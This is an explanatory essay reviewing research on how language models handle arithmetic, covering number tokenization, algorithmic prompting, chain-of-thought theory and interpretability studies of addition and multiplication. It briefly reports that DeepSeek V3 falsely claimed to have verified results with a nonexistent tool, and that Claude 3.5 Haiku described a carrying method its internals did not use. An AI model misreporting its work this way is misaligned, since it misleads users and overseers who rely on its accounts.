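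In newer models, written reasoning affects accuracy much more than the tokenizer does. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 77 percent of additions and 14 percent of multiplications exactly right. With maximal reasoning and the same tokenizer, it got 98 percent of both, though it averaged almost 9,000 tokens per multiplication. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, went from 21 to 42 percent on multiplication. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the proprietary ones used them anyway.

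The models in that comparison differ in much more than their tokenizers, so Kreitner and colleagues also trained small models, with 117 million parameters, that differed in how they represented numbers. Tokens of up to three digits gave 93 percent accuracy on addition and 29 percent on multiplication, while single-digit tokens gave 96 and 78 percent. The format can therefore matter more for multiplication than for addition. But most of the advantage of single digits depended on training on easy problems first. Another score for multiplication roughly measures how many leading digits are right. Without the easy problems first, the single-digit model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.48, not far above the 0.34 of the model with longer tokens.

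### One token for a whole number

A more radical remedy gives every number a single token, whatever its length, and puts its value into the vector the network receives. Kreitner and colleagues compared three such methods. *xVal* multiplies one fixed vector by the number's value, which limits precision. *FoNE* represents a number *x* by sines and cosines with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, like clock hands that turn at different speeds. *BitTokens*, their own method, uses the 64 binary digits that computers normally use to store decimal numbers.

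Each representation makes some operations easier than others. In FoNE, every clock hand is a complex number of the form e^(2πi*x*/*T*), where *T* is its period. For a sum,

e^(2πi(*x* + *y*)/*T*) = e^(2πi*x*/*T*) × e^(2πi*y*/*T*),

so the network can add two numbers by turning each hand separately, with no carries. Kreitner and colleagues argue that multiplication has no such shortcut, because the network would first have to recover the digits from the clock hands. Their small models, trained on several tasks at once, bear this out:

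| Representation | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of up to three digits | 93% | 29% |
| Single digits | 96% | 78% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3% |
| FoNE | 77% | 16% |
| BitTokens | 98% | 98% |

The last row shows that a small transformer can multiply 15-digit numbers in a single step, given a suitable representation and 30 million examples. It doesn't show that the network could multiply larger numbers, because the test problems came from the same range as the training problems. BitTokens lost most of their advantage on multiplication when training didn't start with easy problems.

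Ordinary models already represent short numbers well. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found a similar wave structure in the number-token vectors of most of the open models it examined, and showed that the numbers can be decoded from those vectors almost perfectly. Imprecise vectors explained some of the models' arithmetic errors, and correcting the vectors raised accuracy. So most of these models encode which number a token stands for, and many of their errors must arise later in the computation.

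The tokens a model writes may matter more than those it reads. Baeumel and colleagues trained small networks on three-digit addition, varying the input and output tokens separately. Networks that wrote one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, however they read the problem, while those that had to write the whole sum as one token often did not. But in both setups where the network read numbers one way and wrote them the other, the best runs reached about 99 percent, so the difference is in how easily a network learns the task, not whether it can. They also surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different number tokens without mentioning the difference.

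### Is sensitivity to format a sign of pattern matching?

A general procedure for addition works on numbers regardless of how they are written. A defender of the pattern-matching hypothesis could therefore argue that the tokenization results support it, since the accuracy of a model that had learned to add would not depend on how the digits were split into tokens.

Unfamiliar numerals are stronger evidence of this than commas. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in the digits of 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. The accuracy of four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, fell by roughly 66 to 87 percent on average. Tokenization explains part of the drop, because rare digits often take several tokens each, but the script still made a large difference when a statistical analysis of three of the models accounted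 for tokenization.

The models could usually read the digits. When asked only to convert numbers into ordinary digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 92 percent of the time and GPT-4o 89 percent. They could also do the arithmetic in ordinary digits, but they often failed to combine the two steps. This is another compositionality gap, with the converted number as the bridge. Reddy and colleagues found that naming the script in the prompt didn't help, but a list showing which digit was which raised accuracy greatly.

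These results fit a skill tied to the usual way of writing numbers. They don't fit the idea that the model recalls stored answers, since a list of ten digits contains no sums. They also don't rule out a procedure that works once the input is in the right form. A person who can add but has only just learned the Thai digits would do badly at mental arithmetic with them, and much better after rewriting the problem in familiar digits.

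## Detailed prompts and written steps

Models that failed at arithmetic in unfamiliar scripts did much better once the prompt listed the value of each digit, so they had failed partly for lack of information. Defenders of language models explain other failures similarly, arguing that the model could have carried out the procedure but the prompt left it unclear or the model had no room to write down its work. Researchers have tested the first explanation by writing better prompts, and the second is partly a question about the mathematics of transformers.

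### Spelling out every step of addition

A worked example can fit more than one rule. For instance, a prompt might show 182 + 376 added column by column. The right-hand column, 2 + 6, has no carry, and the next, 8 + 7, carries 1. This fits the correct rule, that a column carries when it adds up to 10 or more, but it also fits the rule that the second column always carries. Zhou, Nova and colleagues argue in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) that ordinary prompts leave a model free to pick the wrong rule. Their remedy, *algorithmic prompting*, shows solved examples in enough detail to exclude such misreadings.

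Their prompt for addition has three solved examples, starting with 128 + 367. It first turns the numbers into lists of digits, [1,2,8] and [3,6,7], and counts the digits in each. Every step then does the same things:

1. Copy the digits that remain in each list.
2. Add the last digit of each list and the carry: 8 + 7 + 0 = 15.
3. Take the remainder after division by 10, which is 5, as the next digit of the answer.
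4. Subtract that digit from the sum and divide by 10 to get the new carry: (15 − 5)/10 = 1.

The next step takes [1,2] and [3,6] and computes 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 with no carry. The last step gives 4. The answer grows from [5] to [9,5] to [4,9,5]. Because the model copies the remaining digits at every step, it only has to read the last item of each list and never has to find, for example, the seventh digit from the right.

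Zhou and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, which could handle 8,000 tokens of prompt and answer together. They chose test problems up to about the longest that fit. The baseline in each row is the better of the ordinary prompts they tried or, for parity, random guessing:

| Task | Longest example in the prompt | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
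| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 items | 20 items | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The lengths for the first three tasks are answer lengths. The parity task is to determine whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

The addition result is impressive, since the test sums were almost four times as long as any in the prompt. The multiplication problems were a much weaker test of length, because their answers were only one digit longer than those in the examples, one factor was always below 1,000, and Codex multiplied numbers of up to three digits by a single digit without showing any work.

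Zhou and colleagues also checked whether Codex was following the prompt or merely copying its layout. Whenever its final sum was right, all its intermediate steps were right too. Dziri and colleagues had found errors in the working behind most of fine-tuned GPT-3's correct answers on one unfamiliar size of multiplication. Zhou and colleagues then put mistakes into the prompt, such as 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 where the digits were 8 and 7. Mistakes in a few steps lowered accuracy only slightly, but mistakes in every step brought it close to zero. Codex should have done better than that if it had been adding in its own way and using the prompt only as a template. In earlier studies of ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, wrong reasoning in the examples had made little difference to accuracy.

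So a 2022 model could carry out a procedure on problems much longer than its examples, but the prompt had supplied that procedure. With plain question-and-answer examples, the same model got fewer than one in ten of the 19-digit sums right, so its training had probably not given it a general procedure for addition that it would use unprompted. The reply that models were "asked badly" is only partly right here, because a prompt that teaches the whole algorithm does more than clarify the question.

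Codex also relied on the usual meanings of words in the prompt. The researchers wrote a mostly symbolic version of the prompt, with labels such as "Len" for the length of a list. Accuracy fell when they replaced the labels with meaningless strings, and fell much more when they used misleading labels, such as "Min" for a maximum. The worked steps were otherwise the same, so these changes would not have affected a system that followed only the rules in the prompt.

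### Copying mistakes and interference

In the addition problems that Zhou and colleagues analyzed, Codex never made a mistake in adding two digits and a carry. Its most common mistakes were in copying, and in 54 percent of its wrong answers it had miscopied the remaining digits of the second number at some point. Most first mistakes came early in the solution, when the lists of digits were longest. Codex was therefore losing track of digits within a procedure it was otherwise following.

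These mistakes help clarify the dispute over subgraph matching. There are only 200 ways to add two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and Codex may well have memorized them all, as people who know the addition table have. When the steps are this small, combining remembered pieces is the same as following the procedure if the model always chooses the right piece. The two differ if the model fails to do so on problems unlike those it has seen.

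Detailed prompts have drawbacks too. They left too little room in Codex's context for some longer problems, such as multiplications written as repeated additions. They can also interfere with other skills. When Zhou and colleagues put the addition algorithm into a prompt for grade-school word problems and had Codex use it, Codex got worse at working out what to add.

They tried to avoid this by dividing the work between two copies of the model. The first read the word problem and passed each addition to the second, whose prompt contained the algorithm. On 50 problems with large numbers, this raised the share of correct additions from 61.9 to 98.4 percent but lowered the share of problems that the first copy set up correctly from 70.6 to 57.7 percent. Overall accuracy still doubled, from 27.4 to 55.8 percent.

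### How written tokens add computation

Algorithmic prompts make a model write much more than usual, so some of the benefit may come from the extra length. Extra length alone was not enough for Codex, which did extremely badly when the prompt used a terse scratchpad, but there are good reasons to think length matters.

The number of layers limits how many dependent operations a transformer can do before it writes a token, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Wider layers let the network do more operations in parallel, but they don't let it do more in sequence. Each token the model writes gives it another pass through the layers, and that pass can start from the earlier result.

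A model might be given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. If it writes down the new order after every instruction, it has to carry out only one rearrangement at a time, but if it has to give the final order immediately, it must combine all the instructions within its layers. It can do this in fewer rounds by combining neighboring instructions in pairs, then combining the results, and so on, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

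In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a task of this kind and on two others that seem to require long chains of dependent steps. Without written steps, the networks needed many layers or failed. With written steps, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers. For comparison, the researchers also used modular addition, in which a network can process all the inputs in parallel. One layer was enough to tell whether a sum was odd or even.

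### What the proofs say

The mathematical results use *circuits*, networks of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose size grows only polynomially, and which may include gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰. The class NC¹, which contains TC⁰, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Nearly all specialists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, and many results about what transformers can't do depend on this conjecture.

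Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, apply the theory to evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They prove that, if the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer all such problems directly unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. But a five-layer transformer whose width does not depend on the length of the arithmetic expression can write out a correct solution, performing one operation at each step and copying the rest of the expression. They also prove that transformers with written steps can carry out a broad class of dynamic-programming algorithms.

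How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, distinguish three cases:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks the order of the cups.
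- If it can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof, a transformer imitates one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that reads *n* tokens and writes *t* tokens, and doing so takes roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, so a limited number of written steps adds only limited computing power. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealized form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture.

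Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, as long as the transformer's width grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit is a computation graph with a gate at each node, so in principle a model can evaluate a graph of any depth by writing out one node at a time.

The proofs do not guarantee that training will find suitable weights, but Feng and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, including two dynamic-programming problems. Networks that answered directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy, while networks trained on worked solutions learned to solve the problems and did well on inputs longer than those in training. The researchers take this as a sign that these networks had learned the underlying reasoning process.

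That finding shows that models trained on written steps do not always fail on problems longer than those in their training data, although GPT-3, fine-tuned on scratchpads, failed just beyond its training sizes in the earlier experiments. In the theoretical setup of Feng and colleagues, every number is a single token, so the model does not have to keep the digits of long numbers aligned. Differences like this may explain why one group's models succeeded on longer problems and the other's did not.

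### Multiplication does not require written steps

These theorems explain fewer failures than one might expect. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that sequential reasoning is hard for transformers, citing the finding that GPT-4's accuracy falls as computation graphs get deeper. But the graphs for multiplication follow the school method, and multiplication can be done in far fewer sequential steps than that method uses.

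Addition is a simpler example. The school method adds the columns from right to left, because each sum may include a carry from the column before. But whether a column receives a carry depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and otherwise there is none. All the carries can therefore be worked out at the same time.

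*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply integers of any length without written steps, if its width grows polynomially with the length and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length. For addition, the width can also stay fixed. If the precision is fixed instead of growing, Li and colleagues show that transformers answering directly fall into AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. A classic result in complexity theory shows that multiplication is outside AC⁰.

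These theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish anything definite about four-digit numbers. GPT-2 Small's success at multiplying nine-digit numbers without written steps is better evidence for numbers of practical length. It suggests that GPT-4's failure at four digits came from its training rather than from a limit on what transformers can express.

GPT-4 could still have run out of layers if it had learned the school method of multiplication and was trying to use it internally, even though it had enough layers for a parallel method. A model that fails to discover a parallel method is not necessarily matching patterns, since textbooks rarely teach such methods and people do not multiply that way either.

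### Written steps that follow the training data

A model that writes out steps may be imitating solutions from its training data instead of carrying out a procedure. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, propose that written reasoning is this kind of imitation, and that it works only as far as new problems resemble the training data. To test this, they trained transformers with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on an artificial task, so that they knew everything the models had seen.

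The task applies two operations to a short string of letters. One, which can be called *encode*, replaces every letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, *move*, takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model gets a string and two operations, writes the string that results from the first operation, and then gives the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models on some pairs of operations and tested them on others:

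| Trained on | Tested on | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| encode–encode, encode–move, move–encode | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| encode–move, move–encode, move–move | encode–encode | 100% | 0.01% |
| encode–move | move–encode | 0% | 100% |
| move–encode | encode–move | 0% | 100% |

On pairs they had seen in training, the models were always right. In the top two rows, they performed the first operation correctly and then went wrong. For example, encoding HUSP twice should give UHFC and then HUSP again. A model trained only on encode–move correctly wrote UHFC, but then labeled the second operation as a move and answered HFCU, which is the correct result of moving UHFC.

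The bottom two rows show the opposite mismatch. The models wrote the intermediate string for the order they had learned instead of the order in the question, but their answers were correct because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers added a third operation for which order does matter, accuracy in the corresponding tests was zero. Correct answers in the first experiment were therefore not evidence that the models had followed the instructions.

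Changes in length had equally large effects. Models trained on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and their output was often closer to four letters long than it should have been. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on data from the artificial task. Both were perfect on familiar pairs of operations. On a new pair made from familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52 percent and Qwen3-14B-Instruct 0.01 percent. After training on problems with two operations, neither model scored above 0.26 percent on problems with one or three.

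Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that asking for written steps restricts a model to imitating forms of reasoning from its training text and does not bring out any abstract reasoning ability.

The experiment is good evidence that writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a model follows a general procedure. The models could write out their work and perform both operations, but they chose the next step by following a familiar pattern. Codex had also performed individual steps well and made its mistakes in keeping track of the problem, but it did much better overall.

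The training data were very narrow, however. In the top row of the table, every training example that began with a move continued with an encoding, so the rule "after a move, encode" fits those examples as well as the intended rule does. Likewise, a model trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence about how long an answer to a five-letter question should be. Accuracy on new lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text differently so that the models saw a range of lengths.

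The models also learned new combinations quickly when the training data included about 15 examples of the new kind per 100,000. Zhao and colleagues regard such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But so few examples probably could not have taught the operations from scratch, so the models must have reused much of what they already knew. They may have lacked mainly evidence about how to read the new instruction.

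One of their format tests can also change the number of steps in a problem. It deletes a token from the question, and if that token names an operation, only one step remains. A model that fails on the result may be struggling with the new number of steps rather than the new format.

Zhao and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem as well. It says that, with high probability, a model's average error on test problems is at most

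training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

where *B* is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit, so it guarantees good results when Δ is small but does not predict bad ones when Δ is large. If none of the test problems could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, which is twice the worst possible error. The theorem then allows anything from perfect accuracy to complete failure. It also applies to any learner, including one that has acquired the general procedure.

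Extending the conclusion to commercial models is harder still. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task may not capture the richness of natural language, and that outsiders can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's secret training data. The second limitation is serious for their hypothesis because, without a way to measure that distance without looking at the model's score, a defender can explain any success by saying the problem was close to the training data and any failure by saying it was far away.

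### Multiplication in models of 2025 and 2026

Long multiplication has since become much easier for the best models. In *LLM Mental Math*, the programmer sanand0 (2025) asked 67 models to calculate seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update that gave models five attempts at each product, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

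In May 2025, the test marked every model wrong on the largest product, though OpenAI's reasoning models solved the other six. The result for the largest product is unreliable because the answer key contained a rounded value. The exact product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, has more digits than JavaScript's ordinary numbers can store exactly, so the test may have marked correct answers as wrong. sanand0 fixed the key in 2026 but did not retest the older models.

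The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than 35 correct answers would usually be, because they cover only seven different problems. A model that solves the largest product 55 percent of the time would get it right on all five attempts about 5 percent of the time. The factors in that product are the digits from 1 to 9 in descending and ascending order. This pattern makes the product a popular curiosity, so its answer is probably in most models' training data. The summary of results does not state whether the models reasoned privately before answering or had access to a calculator. The test, which its creator calls informal, shows that these models can produce the right answers but provides little evidence of how they do it.

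In one visible solution, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make a multiplication easier. This step uses a property that holds for all numbers, and choosing a convenient round number takes more than repeating the school method. DeepSeek V3's solution included a claim that it had checked its results with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist, so a model's written account of its work can include steps that never happened.

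Kreitner and colleagues ran a more rigorous test, which provides better evidence. GPT-5 got most long products wrong with minimal reasoning and nearly all of them right with maximal reasoning. There are far too many pairs of long numbers for a model to have stored their products. Unless GPT-5 used an undisclosed calculator, the result refutes the claim that written steps cannot overcome a transformer's difficulty with long multiplication. It also shows that a model's low score without reasoning is a poor guide to what it can do with reasoning.

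That success does not show that GPT-5 has a procedure that works at every length. Its developers may have trained it on worked multiplications of the same size, in which case the test was in-distribution. To find out, an experimenter would need to know the lengths used in training and test whether accuracy drops suddenly beyond them, as it did for the fine-tuned GPT-3, or declines gradually as errors accumulate. Checking every written step, as Zhou and colleagues did with Codex, would also help, but outsiders can't do this when a company hides its model's full reasoning.

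## What networks compute internally when they do arithmetic

GPT-5's correct answers to long multiplications don't show how it computed them. Researchers who have a model's weights can record what each part of the network does on a problem, then change that part and see whether the answer changes.

Each layer of a transformer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and *neurons*, which transform the information at a single position. Studies of arithmetic usually try to identify which heads and neurons matter and what they respond to.

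### Neurons that respond to number patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal computations of four open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) as they answered short problems such as 226 − 68. The numbers in the problems ranged from 0 to 300, and each number, including the answer, was a single token. The models answered without writing out any steps.

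To find which components mattered in computing 226 − 68, the researchers used *activation patching*. They first ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded the output of every component. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced the output of one component with the recorded one. If this made the model less likely to answer 158 or more likely to answer 38, the component was important to the calculation.

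In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in the upper half of the network then produce the answer there. Patching single neurons identified a small subset of these neurons. For each of the four basic operations, about 1.5 percent of the neurons in each layer (200) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behavior.

Many of these neurons follow a recognizable rule. One is strongly active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers or the result leaves a certain remainder after division or has a certain digit in a certain place, or when the two numbers are equal. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the selected neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one such rule. It counted a match if the rule covered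 more than 60 percent of the problems that most activated the neuron, so many of the matches are approximate.

Several rules together can determine an answer that none of them determines alone. In an invented example, one set of neurons raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of results that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. Real neurons also add to the scores of likely answers instead of eliminating the others. Each neuron adds only a small amount, but the right answer gets the highest total score.

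Unlike a stored answer, a rule of this kind applies to thousands of problems. Of the 45,451 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 that don't give a negative result, about 4,200 give a result between 150 and 180, and most of these probably never appeared in the training text in that form. The neuron also can't be the start of the calculation, because the network must already have compared the two numbers to determine whether the result is in that range.

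### What happens without the rules

A neuron might respond to a pattern without contributing to the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues tested what happened when they switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. Other rules still favored the right answer, and some neurons missed problems that their rule should have covered, so accuracy didn't collapse.

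They then chose a problem and removed only neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of important neurons chosen at random. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same happened in versions of Pythia saved earlier in training, back to the first that did arithmetic well. The rules therefore seem to have developed gradually rather than replacing an earlier method.

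On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than to the ones it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a shortage of rules. However, the neurons' combined effect in favor of the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The removal experiments are good evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence of how well such a method can work. Llama 3 70B got 99 percent of the subtractions and multiplications right, while Pythia got only 30 percent of the additions and 4 percent of the subtractions. Both models appear to use rules of thumb, so using them does not by itself predict failure.

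The study also covers only numbers that fit into one token. A model that receives 226 and 68 as single tokens can't subtract them digit by digit in the usual way, as taught in school. The researchers acknowledge that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

### Two paths to the sum of 36 and 59

The circuit study that found both real two-step reasoning and shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku also examined addition. The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate Haiku's layers using units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They used it to map how the units influenced one another on a given problem, then tested the map by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku.

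For 36 + 59, the map shows two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum by combining units for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other determines the last digit. Units for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a unit that works like one entry in an addition table, which then activates units for sums that end in 5. The two paths combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

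This method has no separate carrying step. The estimate already accounts for 6 + 9 being more than 10, and it only has to be within 5 of the true sum. If it were off by more, the answer would have the right last digit but the wrong tens digit.

Changing Haiku's activity mostly had the effects the map predicts. When the researchers suppressed the units for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the units for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the map is not exact. Suppressing the rough estimates of the two numbers weakened the path for size but did not affect the path for the last digit.

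The table entry for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises, so the skill is not tied to the surface form of addition problems. In one text, Haiku had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the entry for 6 + 9 helped produce the 5. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

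The network needs such table entries for a mathematical reason. A neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose a neuron has one input that depends only on the first number and another that depends only on the second, and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for these two problems contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so both pairs of totals have the same positive sum. At least one of the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then be positive, so the neuron also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. A neuron that detects only a sum of 5 therefore can't work directly from the two numbers and needs an intermediate step.

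When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The map for that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Haiku learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but its own way of adding developed separately during training. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence that it used that method, which limits what can be learned by asking a model whether it reasons or matches patterns.

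### A small network that learned to multiply

Both studies so far looked at problems that the models can usually solve. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* compares a network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with one that did not. Both networks had the same design, with two layers of four attention heads. They were trained from scratch on the same 80,800 problems, about 0.1 percent of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

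The first network trained only on questions and answers, and got about 1 percent of new products right. A larger one with 12 layers did no better. The second network got 100 percent right after training with implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes the written steps during training. Deng and colleagues used this method to teach GPT-2 Small to multiply.

Two common explanations, tokenization and digit order, can't explain the first network's failure. Each digit had its own token, and the network wrote the units digit first, so it reached the columns that produce a carry before it needed the carry. The second network had seen so few of the possible problems that memorization can't explain its success.

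The difficulty lies in the middle of the product. The school method can be rearranged so that the network computes one column of the answer at a time. For each column, it adds every product of two digits that belongs there, plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of the total goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. For 347 × 86, this gives:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
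|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 50 | 8 | 58 | 8 |
| Thousands | 3 × 8 = 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
| Ten-thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands column adds four products of digits, and the carry into it depends on six more. The network has to gather the digits for all of these from different places in the question. In ordinary training, the first network quickly learned the first two digits it wrote and the last one, then learned the third. It never learned the other four. About 81 percent of its individual digits were right, so its answers could be close to the correct product, but they were almost never entirely correct.

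To find out which digits of the question the two networks were using, the researchers changed one digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer depended on the digits they should, but some of these connections were missing in the failed network. The researchers could also read the column totals much more accurately from the successful network's internal state than from the failed network's.

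### How it stores and retrieves partial products

The successful network divides the work between its two layers. At each position in the text, a head in the first layer attends to only two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about the pair at that position. By the time the network starts to write the answer, it has stored many such pairs. Heads in the second layer then attend to the positions that hold the pairs for the current column.

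For example, the hundreds column needs the products of three pairs of digits: hundreds × units, tens × tens and units × hundreds. One first-layer head stores the two tens digits at the position of the second factor's hundreds digit. Another stores the first factor's units digit and the second factor's hundreds digit at the same position. When the network outputs the hundreds digit of the answer, a second-layer head retrieves both pairs from that position. It retrieves the remaining pair, and the pairs needed for the carry, from other positions.

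This arrangement is a computation graph of the kind that Dziri and colleagues drew for multiplication, spread over the positions of the text. The network learned it without instructions about where to store anything. A head stores a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. This sum identifies the pair, for example 7 and 8, but the network still has to compute the product, 56.

The successful network also represents digits in an orderly way. A plot of its last internal state places the five even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the five odd digits at the corners of another. The researchers describe this pattern with sine and cosine waves, similar to the clock hands of the FoNE number format. A combination of six waves reproduces the values for the ten digits with a typical fit of 0.99, where 1 is perfect; random values would give about 0.56. The researchers also report a perfect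 fit with the full set of ten independent waves, but this is uninformative because such a set can reproduce any ten values.

If the first network failed because it never learned to gather the right digits, a training signal that rewards gathering them should help. The researchers therefore trained a new two-layer network to also make the column total readable from two of its attention heads at each digit of the answer. The network got 99 percent of the products right without ever seeing written steps, and its heads formed a similar pattern of storage and retrieval.

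This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, although the extra task in effect gives the network the intermediate results, since the column total contains everything needed for the current digit and the next carry. The researchers acknowledge that the remedy works only for this task.

Ordinary training does badly with small networks and modest amounts of data, but it isn't certain to fail. GPT-2 Small did better than these networks when it trained on direct answers, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on far more examples did much better still.

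### Multiplication on a grid

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that the distance between digits is not the real difficulty, and uses a grid instead of a line of text.

Each cell in the grid starts with the product of one binary digit from each factor. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, four cells start with 1. At every step, the numbers move diagonally toward the first column, which collects the totals 1, 2 and 1. Carrying turns these into 1001, which is 9.

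A network with 321 parameters learned this updating rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. The program then applied the network repeatedly until the grid stopped changing. The results were correct on every test problem, up to factors of 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). No other result in this debate extends nearly as far beyond the training sizes.

However, the network only had to add and carry, because the grid already contained every partial product before the network started. During training, a hand-written version of the algorithm supplied the correct next state of the grid from random points in the calculation. Each cell also came with a signal showing whether its number was odd or even, which is most of what binary carrying requires. After each step, the program rounded all values to whole numbers, so small errors could not build up. The experiment shows that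 a small network can learn one simple local step perfectly and repeat it thousands of times, but not that it could discover how to multiply.

The paper also reports tests of five other networks on the same grid, including three small transformers. It says that all five learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. But one of the five, as described, processes each cell without access to its neighbors, so it could not have predicted which number would move in from the next cell. The claim that all five learned the step perfectly therefore can't be right. The comparison needs an independent check before it can be treated as strong evidence that a transformer's design makes it harder to extend a procedure to new sizes.

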